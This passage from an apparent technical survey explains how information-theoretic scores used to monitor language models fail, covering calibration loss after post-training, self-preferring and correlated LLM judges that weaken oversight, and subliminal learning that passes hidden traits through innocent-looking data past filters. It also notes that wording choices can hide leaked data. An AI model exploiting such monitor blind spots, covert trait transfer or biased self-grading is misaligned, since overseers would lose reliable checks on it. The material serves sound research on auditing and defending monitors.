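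*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends this split to observers with limited computing power. It uses the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within a computing budget. The information in that model is the data's epiplexity, and the remaining randomness is the time-bounded entropy. A file of randomly generated passwords has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because one password doesn't help a model predict the next.

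The amount of information an observer finds in the same data can depend on the observer's compute budget. A good pseudorandom generator is a short program, so its output has low Kolmogorov complexity, but an observer without the seed can't tell that output from noise. Computation can also create structure. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules produce patterns that move and collide. An observer with unlimited compute would run the rules, while a limited one can do better by learning how the patterns behave. Finzi and colleagues make the same point about AlphaZero, which became a superhuman game player from short rules and no human games, though under Shannon's or Kolmogorov's theory it would have learned almost nothing.

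Epiplexity also depends on what information the observer already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a program that simulates market crises. A model given only the simulated prices can learn a lot from them, but their epiplexity may collapse for a model that also has the simulator's code.

Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity in two ways. The simpler estimate is the area under a model's loss curve above its final loss, much like the excess description length. The more rigorous one adds up the KL divergence between a teacher model and a student during training. The simpler estimate can be large because the model learns slowly, not because the dataset is rich. In the original example with 1,000 labels, probe B has the larger area, 255 bits against 160, only because its layer makes the same labels harder to learn.

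Epiplexity is meant for choosing training data, and Finzi and colleagues found that it tracked how well models handled unfamiliar tasks. They stress that it measures how much structure a model extracts, whether or not that structure is relevant to a particular task. A safety team could use it to tell a learnable dataset from noise, but would need another test to show whether the model was learning chemistry or how to make a weapon.

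## When the probabilities are wrong or mean something else

Every tool described so far relies on a measuring model's probabilities. Those probabilities can be inaccurate, and after post-training they may no longer be estimates of how people write. Either problem can change a text's score even if the text stays the same.

### Calibration and calibration error

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 should be correct. Researchers usually test this with multiple-choice questions, where a single token (A, B, C or D) is the whole answer.

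The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by their stated probability, takes the gap between probability and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average probability in bin|

Here are invented results for 100 answers:

| Average stated probability | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
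| 0.95 | 50 | 40 (80%) | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 (70%) | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 (55%) | 0 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points.

Poor calibration adds bits to the KL divergence. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave its chosen answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. If each answer is counted as either right or wrong, the mismatch adds about 0.01 bits per answer for GPT-4 and about 1.1 bits for GPT-3.5.

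### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose a text alternates between A and B. A model based only on letter frequencies gives each letter a probability of 1/2 every time. Each letter appears half the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But it assigns 1 bit to every letter of a text that a better model could predict completely.

A model that gives each English word its overall frequency as its probability would have zero calibration error but would overstate the information in almost every sentence. Shannon estimated 2.62 bits per letter from word frequencies, compared with roughly 1 bit for people who could see the preceding text. A 60-letter sentence would therefore get about 157 bits instead of about 60.

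Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found a similar separation in real models. Among base models that answered without reasoning first, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated.

Their explanation for good calibration is that pretraining removes easily corrected errors. If a model is right 60% of the time when it states 70%, lowering that probability to 60% would reduce its cross-entropy by about 0.03 bits per question, so training to reduce cross-entropy should make this correction. Good calibration shows that few such corrections remain, but the model may still fail to use information in the text that would help it predict the next word. Anyone choosing a measuring model should therefore also check its cross-entropy on the kind of text it will score.

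### What post-training does to probabilities

Suppose the answer to a certain kind of question is A in 70% of cases and B in 30%, and nothing in the question shows which. A base model gets the lowest loss by giving A a probability of 0.7. Now suppose a developer trains the model with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the model answers A with probability *p*, then

expected reward = 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*)

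which is highest when *p* is 1. The model learns to answer A every time, which raises its accuracy from 58% to 70%. But the surprisal of A falls from 0.51 bits to zero, and the surprisal of B rises from 1.74 bits without limit. The probabilities are now a policy for answering questions, and no longer estimate how often each answer occurs.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so training models for high scores rewards confident guesses.

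OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made its calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the same effect in six newer open-weight models. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and tested the post-trained models with and without the chat template, the markers that separate a user's turns from the assistant's.

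| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | ECE, post-trained with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points. The template added another 2.7 points of error. With the template, Gemma 3 4B got 58% of the questions right, so its error of 0.42 is about what it would have if it were certain of every answer. (The paper describes scoring all four options, but errors this large are possible only if the figures cover the chosen answer alone.)

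Some commercial models give many of their answers a probability of 1.0. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini did this on 45.7% of MMLU questions and GPT-4o on 22.7%. Those answers all have a surprisal of zero, so a tool can't use surprisal to find the doubtful ones.

Studies disagree about which stage of post-training harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The version fine-tuned only on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, while the one also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers did not. This fits their theory, because fine-tuning on examples still minimises cross-entropy. But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that instruction tuning led to overconfidence regardless of the dataset, and identified fine-tuning on examples as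 a cause.

Post-training also moves a model's writing away from human text. Anand and colleagues searched a large collection of text from before 2023 for word sequences that also appeared in writing by humans and models. In all five kinds of writing they tested, the matching sequences were longest for human writers, shorter for base models and shortest for post-trained ones. A post-trained measuring model is therefore likely to overstate the surprisal of human wording that an assistant would avoid.

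### Temperature, tokens and text length

Temperature divides every logit by a fixed number before the model converts logits to probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.988 and 0.012 and raises the rarer token's surprisal from 3.3 bits to 6.4. A temperature of 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25 and lowers that surprisal to 2 bits. If an engineer sets a threshold using probabilities computed before temperature is applied, then uses it on probabilities computed afterward, the same text can get a different verdict.

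Token boundaries affect per-token averages more than totals. Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT* reports that one file of code takes 681 tokens with GPT-5's vocabulary and 1,178 with Claude's newest. The same total would therefore give per-token averages that differ by a factor of 1.7.

Token boundaries can also change the total, because a vocabulary usually allows several ways to split a word. Pickled ML's *Finding Optimal Tokenizers* (2026) gives the example of "Queue", which could be split as Q-ue-ue or Qu-e-ue. The model's probability for the word is the sum over every possible split, but a scoring tool normally uses only one. If the usual split has a probability of 0.010 and the others add up to 0.002, the tool reports 6.6 bits instead of the correct 6.4.

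Text length matters even when the expected surprisal per token stays the same, because averages over short texts vary more. Suppose the tokens of harmless text average 4 bits with a standard deviation of 4 bits, and vary independently. The average then has a standard deviation of 0.8 bits over 25 tokens and 0.2 bits over 400 tokens. If these averages follow a bell curve, a threshold of 5 bits flags about 11% of the short texts and fewer than one in three million of the long ones. For the same reason, comparisons between sources need texts of similar length. Anand and colleagues kept only model-written continuations within 20% of the length of the human original.

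### Chat templates, languages and domains

The same words can get different probabilities depending on who appears to have written them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question and a possible answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and measured the probability of "true." That probability was on average 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn than when it was in the user's turn, and 31 points higher for Gemma 3 4B. The wording of the question matters too, and *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that paraphrasing affected the chat version of Llama 2 more than the base version. A tool that scores conversations should therefore use the same template to set its threshold and to apply it.

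When a language has little training data, a message's total information can measure higher than in English while its average per token measures lower. Suppose a 200-character message has an entropy of 1 bit per character in both English and Yoruba, but the measuring model's KL divergence adds 0.2 bits per character in English and 1.5 in Yoruba. The expected total is then 240 bits in English and 500 in Yoruba. If the tokeniser, designed mostly for English, cuts the Yoruba into more than about 2.1 times as many tokens, the average per token will be lower in Yoruba.

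| | English | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Total surprisal | 240 bits | 500 bits |
| Tokens | 50 | 125 |
| Bits per token | 4.8 | 4.0 |

With these invented figures, the same message would count for twice as many bits toward a cap on total bits in Yoruba as in English, while a perplexity filter would rate the Yoruba version slightly less suspicious.

Thresholds also transfer badly between domains. Suppose harmless prose averages 4 bits per token, with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits between documents. A threshold that flags documents above 5.2 bits per token flags about 1% of them. If technical manuals average 5 bits with the same spread, that threshold flags about a third of them. Non-native writers have faced false accusations of using AI for a similar reason, because their essays had lower perplexity than AI-text detectors' thresholds for human writing.

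### One meaning in several wordings

Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with these probabilities:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.3 |
| "It's Paris" | 0.3 |
| "The capital of France is Paris" | 0.3 |
| "Rome" | 0.1 |

Three of the four wordings mean Paris, so adding their probabilities gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for Rome. The entropy over these two meanings is only 0.47 bits. The entropy over the four wordings is 1.90 bits, which on its own would suggest that the model is quite unsure. The extra 1.43 bits come from the choice among three equally likely ways of saying Paris, which adds log₂ 3 bits 90% of the time.

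The entropy over meanings is called semantic entropy. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues used it in 2024 to find answers that a model may have made up. To estimate semantic entropy, a program samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and estimates the probability of each meaning from the size of its group.

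A tool that estimates a model's uncertainty should remove the extra 1.43 bits, because they don't measure its uncertainty about the capital. A tool that limits leaks has to keep them, because an attacker who controls the sampling can hide data in the choice of wording.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether probabilities over meanings are calibrated, using trivia, factual questions and mathematics. They sampled 50 answers to each question and compared the share that agreed with the most common answer with how often that answer was correct. In over 650 tests, base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in one word or a full sentence. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

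Written reasoning also disrupted calibration in mathematics, leaving base models underconfident. On school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the 50 samples agreed on it. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a model can be calibrated over meanings only if it can roughly predict its own answer before it starts writing, which it can't do when it has to work the answer out.

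Low semantic entropy doesn't show that an answer is true, because a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in every sample.

### Perplexity, facts and irrelevant words

A model can have a low perplexity because it predicts grammar and style well, even if it predicts facts poorly. Suppose model A predicts style better than model B and saves 0.1 bits per token on a 500-token article, or 50 bits in total. Model B predicts ten of the article's facts better and saves 4 bits on each, or 40 bits. Model A uses 10 fewer bits overall, so it has the lower perplexity despite being worse at predicting the facts.

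Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) describe a case like this in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 2021 language model, on Wikipedia articles with and without differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit how much the model can learn from any single example. The models then wrote articles from titles alone, and an automatic checker compared each claim with the real article.

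On science topics, the privately trained model often had lower perplexity than the ordinary model, but on average 53.6% of its claims were correct, compared with 56.1% for the ordinary model. People who checked a small sample of articles about AI also found more errors in the privately trained model's writing. Perplexity can therefore rank two models in the wrong order for accuracy, but a small difference between two models trained from the same base doesn't show that perplexity and accuracy are unrelated.

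Perplexity can also lead to the right answer for reasons unrelated to the question. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) gave four small base models pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". One prompt labelled the two sentences correctly and another swapped the labels. They then measured how much of the perplexity gap between the prompts came from the words that determine which label is correct, here "herself" and "himself".

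In two grammar tasks and one on stereotypes, the decisive words explained at most half the gap, and full stops explained some of the rest. When the task was to recognise an ambiguous sentence, the decisive words explained more of the gap, and sometimes all of it. High accuracy on a task didn't mean that the gap came from the decisive words.

Some of this spread is expected. An unusual word changes the model's predictions for everything after it, so a full stop may be surprising because of that earlier word. But comparing only total perplexities doesn't show whether a later token's surprisal is connected to the unusual word or irrelevant to it, so users of a tool that does this should look at the surprisal of individual tokens before explaining a verdict.

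### Ageing measuring models

A measuring model's probabilities also go out of date. GPT-2, which some prompt guards still use, came out in 2019, so its training data didn't include the term "Covid-19". The newest models predict even familiar kinds of text better than older ones do, and the gap seems to have grown much faster since early 2026.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's internal measurements of log-perplexity for the first time. They cover 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the measurements. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The measurements use natural logarithms (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still)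 not plateauing*), so in bits the rates are about 0.03 and 0.23 per token per year.

At the newer rate, a measuring model a year behind the newest would assign a 1,000-token program about 225 more bits than the newest model would. Someone using the older model to score novelty could conclude that code is new to the newest model when it is actually routine. An old model does less harm when a company uses it to compress replies under an upload cap, because the replies take up more of the cap but the limit on leaks still holds.

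The exact size of the gap is uncertain. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the test sample is small and that the chart may not correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change happened in 2024, so it can't explain an acceleration in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact of the measurement, which the article calls possible but unlikely. The figures also cover only code, and the gap could differ for letters or news articles.

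Pachocki published the data to argue that AI developers should agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not train models past each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. The companies would also need to score the same text and report bits per character, since their tokenisers and data differ.

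### Repairs

No single repair deals with all of these problems.

| Repair | What it fixes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Score text with a base model | Probabilities that post-training has turned into a policy | Poor predictions for unfamiliar languages and subjects |
| Use bits per character | Averages that depend on the vocabulary | Differences in how well models predict the text |
| Set thresholds by language, length and type of text | False alarms from moving a threshold | The need for enough harmless examples of each kind |
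| Group answers by meaning | Uncertainty that comes only from wording | Mistakes that the model makes consistently |
| Put the model's answer in the user's turn when asking if it is correct | Extra confidence in its own answers | Overconfidence from post-training |
| Replace the measuring model and set new thresholds | Outdated predictions | The gap between public and unreleased models |

Temperature scaling is another option, and it corrects the probabilities afterwards. It chooses the temperature that makes a model's probabilities best fit a set of questions with known answers. This can fix general overconfidence, but it never changes which answer the model ranks first. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need known answers, because it uses the base model as a reference for its post-trained version.

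Temperature scaling fails when a model is wrong more often than it is right. With two outcomes, "correct" and "incorrect", a high enough temperature can bring a stated 90% down towards 50%, but never below it. Platt scaling can go lower because it also shifts the logits up or down. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) compared the two methods on confidence that models stated in words. On one dataset, temperature scaling reduced GPT-5-mini's expected calibration error from 0.624 to 0.351, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.005.

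Platt scaling's near-perfect result may mean very little. The study also reports the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not). The score after Platt scaling was 0.130, and GPT-5-mini would get the same score if it answered about 15% of the questions correctly and gave every answer 15% confidence. It would then be calibrated in the same way as the model that uses only word frequencies, and its confidence couldn't help anyone pick out the correct answers.

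## When the measuring model shares the habits of the model it measures

A calibrated, up-to-date measuring model can still miss a bias it shares with the source. Its score, the average surprisal, is the source's entropy plus the KL divergence between the source and the measuring model. If the two models are identical, the divergence is zero and the score is just the source's entropy. A shared bias therefore doesn't raise the score, and may even lower it, because a source that keeps repeating one claim is easier to predict.

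Suppose that, when asked about a certain policy, a source makes a slanted claim 90% of the time and a balanced claim the other 10%.

| Probability the measuring model gives the slanted claim | Surprisal of that claim | Average surprisal | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (the source itself) | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.8 (a close relative) | 0.32 bits | 0.52 bits | 0.05 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
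| 0.1 | 3.32 bits | 3.00 bits | 2.54 bits |

The last model makes the slant obvious, but only as a disagreement between that model and the source. The numbers would be the same if the source were right and the measuring model were biased.

Shared bias can arise in three ways. A developer may have a model score its own output, as in the top row. Two models may share training data, or one may have been trained on the other's output. Or an auditor may build the reference from the suspect outputs. If half the reference text comes from the source and half from writers who make the slanted claim 10% of the time, the reference gives the claim a probability of 0.5. The log-likelihood ratio for the claim then falls from 3.17 bits to 0.85. If all the text comes from the source, the ratio is zero. Anwar and colleagues pointed out the same circularity in trying to define innocent reasoning.

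### Judges that favour familiar text

Much of the evidence comes from language models used as judges of other models' answers. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that such judges recognise and favour their own answers. Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggested that judges do this because the text is familiar to them. Their judges gave low-perplexity text, meaning text the judge could predict well, higher ratings than people did, whether or not the judge had written it. If so, replacing the judge helps only if the text is less familiar to the new one.

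Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested this with four families of open-weight models. Judges from every family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge scored its own answers. The table shows the average share of support each family's answers received.

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three |
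|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Each row compares different judges on the same answers, which matters because the families differ in quality. If we instead measure how much more the Qwen judge supports Qwen than other families, we get a bias of 16 percentage points, while the same calculation for Yi gives almost none. Those figures mostly reflect that Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse.

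Text from a judge's own model family was much easier for it to predict, at about 1 bit per token compared with 2 bits for other families' text. Adding this difference to the statistical model reduced the same-family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't treat the 61% as the share caused by familiarity, since something else could make an answer both more predictable and better in the judge's view. They also measured only the first 400 characters of each answer. Quality as judged by people doesn't seem to explain the same-family effect, which stayed about the same when they controlled for human verdicts on a subset of the answers.

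Perplexity explains less of a judge's preference when the answers are in different languages. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between an English answer and one in another language, and told them to ignore the language. Most judges leaned towards English. For one judge, M-Prometheus-14B, preference correlated with the difference in log perplexity at only −0.3 to −0.4, so that difference accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation. The language itself explained more, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that noise in their perplexity figures could have led them to underestimate perplexity's role. Even so, correcting a judge's scores for perplexity would probably leave much of the bias towards English.

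Objective criteria don't remove self-preference either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had language models judge whether programs would pass tests that a computer could run. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to say it had passed if the program was its own rather than an unrelated model's. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly overall, so this ratio compares small error rates. The ratio may also have little to do with favouritism, because a model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program may misunderstand it again when grading.

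Pombal and colleagues had no automatic way to check the answers in medical conversations, so they used a majority vote of five judges as the reference. They note that this understates self-preference, because the reference includes a judge from each family. GPT-5 still overrated itself by about 4 points out of 100.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated, so a measure of similarity has to subtract agreement by chance:

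similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between chance agreement and full agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their version uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

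In one study, nine judge models marked the answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The scores a judge gave correlated with its similarity to each model, at 0.84 on average. Some of that correlation is legitimate, since a good judge resembles good models, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

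Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend, and also reports that models make more similar mistakes when they share a developer or base architecture.

Shared mistakes reduce the value of a panel of judges. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, then

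effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine language models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked them to judge whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people was counted as correct. The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with an expected number below one if their errors had been independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94% for the panel.

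Newer judges are more accurate but seem less independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged 91% to 93% of a set of answer pairs correctly, with an error correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, three judges provide as much information as 1.4 independent votes.

Wrong labels in the benchmark could explain part of this. Suppose judges are truly right 95% of the time, with independent errors, but 4% of the labels are wrong. Each judge then appears to be about 91% accurate, and their apparent errors have a correlation of 0.40, because judges that answer correctly are all marked wrong on the mislabelled items. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping labels had little effect, but they report this result for much weaker judges, whose many real mistakes would hide the effect.

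Forecasting has a similar complication. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. But when an outcome is unpredictable and forecasters all sensibly say 50%, their errors will also be in the same direction, whichever way it turns out.

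### Traits that pass through innocent-looking data

Training one model on another's output can create a shared habit that nobody can see in the text. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They prompted a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on those numbers. The student came to prefer owls too.

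The data never mentioned owls, so a filter based on meaning would find nothing. Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that when two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate any of the other's output moves its weights toward the other's, including those responsible for the preference.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced most of the effect to a single direction in the model's activations. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in that direction, and training on the numbers teaches the student a similar shift. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it generated the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference.

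How much a student model picks up from its teacher depends on how closely the two are related. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the closeness of this relationship using small Pythia models. They counted a run as a clear success if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did.

| What teacher and student shared | Clear successes | Median gain in those runs |
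|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary, but they make a very large difference. Larger models show the same pattern. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on numbers written by a Qwen model named cats as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers, while a Llama student trained on the same numbers did so in a few per cent. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), skill at counting letters passed through unrelated answers to a student built on the same model as its teacher, but not to a Nemotron student, which scored 9.5% against 9.3% for its control. Preferences seem to pass between model families more readily through ordinary prose than through numbers.

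Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found the effect when they trained a small adapter added to the model (a method called LoRA), but not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it when they trained all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters.

A measuring model trained on the output of the model it measures may inherit the habit it is supposed to detect. A company that trains a cheap monitor this way, starting from the same base model as its main model, makes the two more alike in ways that inspecting the training data won't reveal.

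### When a close match is better

Some tools work best when the measuring model closely matches the model it measures. Replaying how a reply was sampled requires an exact copy of the model, and the best reference for detecting memorised documents was a training run that differed only in those documents. In both cases the shared habits cancel out and leave the one difference the auditor is looking for, whereas an unrelated model would add many irrelevant differences.

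Another example comes from subliminal learning. Blank and colleagues steered Qwen and OLMo models towards a trait and measured how well each then predicted number sequences from a teacher with that trait. Steering reliably lowered a model's surprisal on its own numbers, but it raised OLMo's surprisal on Qwen's numbers. An auditor looking for such traces would therefore want to measure surprisal with the same model that generated the data.

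But an auditor can't use a closely matched model to study the habits it shares with the source. The ideal measuring model resembles the source in everything except the property under investigation, and an auditor who doesn't yet know what that property is can't be sure that a model meets this condition.

### Finding an independent check

#### Unrelated models

Choosing a measuring model from another company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies, compared with 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that counting companies or model families can overstate how independent a group of models is.

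The correlation between frontier and small open-weight judges was only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel was right less often than GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%). On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%). The extra independence helps only if the added judges are also reasonably accurate. A likelihood tool faces the same trade-off, since a weak, unrelated model will give high surprisal to any text it hasn't learned to predict, whether or not the text is biased.

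#### Human references

Human judgments and human-written text avoid using one model as the standard for another, but they are expensive, and people disagree. Awuni and colleagues' two remaining annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. People can also share a model's slant, which the model may have learned from their writing.

The suspect model shouldn't choose the reference text, even if it writes none of it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that scores existing data by how well it agrees with a biased teacher and keeps the best matches. Tang and colleagues report that preferences can pass between model families through data selected this way.

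#### Planted biases

Auditors can test a measuring model by giving a source a known bias and checking that the score changes. They can then train the same bias into the measuring model to see how much of the signal disappears. This tests only for biases that someone thought to plant, but it can expose a misleading statistic. Hossain and colleagues, for example, introduced shared failures into panels of judges. When most judges failed on the same items, the measured error correlation rose. When fewer judges shared the failures, the correlation could fall even as majority votes became less reliable. A low average correlation is not enough to show that a panel is reliable.

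#### Effects on behaviour

The steganographic gap compares what different readers can do with a text instead of judging the text itself. For training data, the equivalent is to train a student and see how its behaviour changes. The student has to be closely related to the teacher, or the teacher's trait may not show up. The result also depends on the test conditions. After Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, it mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals when the system prompt was the same as in training. With an empty system prompt, the figure was 13%, not far above the original model's 9%.

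That test also requires the auditor to have some idea of what to ask. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines the changes in the student's weights instead, using several datasets from the same teacher. The changes needed for each task vary between datasets, but the hidden trait produces a consistent change. The method isolates this change, and the auditor can then amplify it to see what the trait is, or remove it. The method recovered the animal preferences without the auditor specifying what to look for, and removing them barely affected the student's performance on its tasks. A harmless habit that runs through all the datasets, such as a writing style, could presumably produce a consistent change too, so someone still has to interpret what the method finds.
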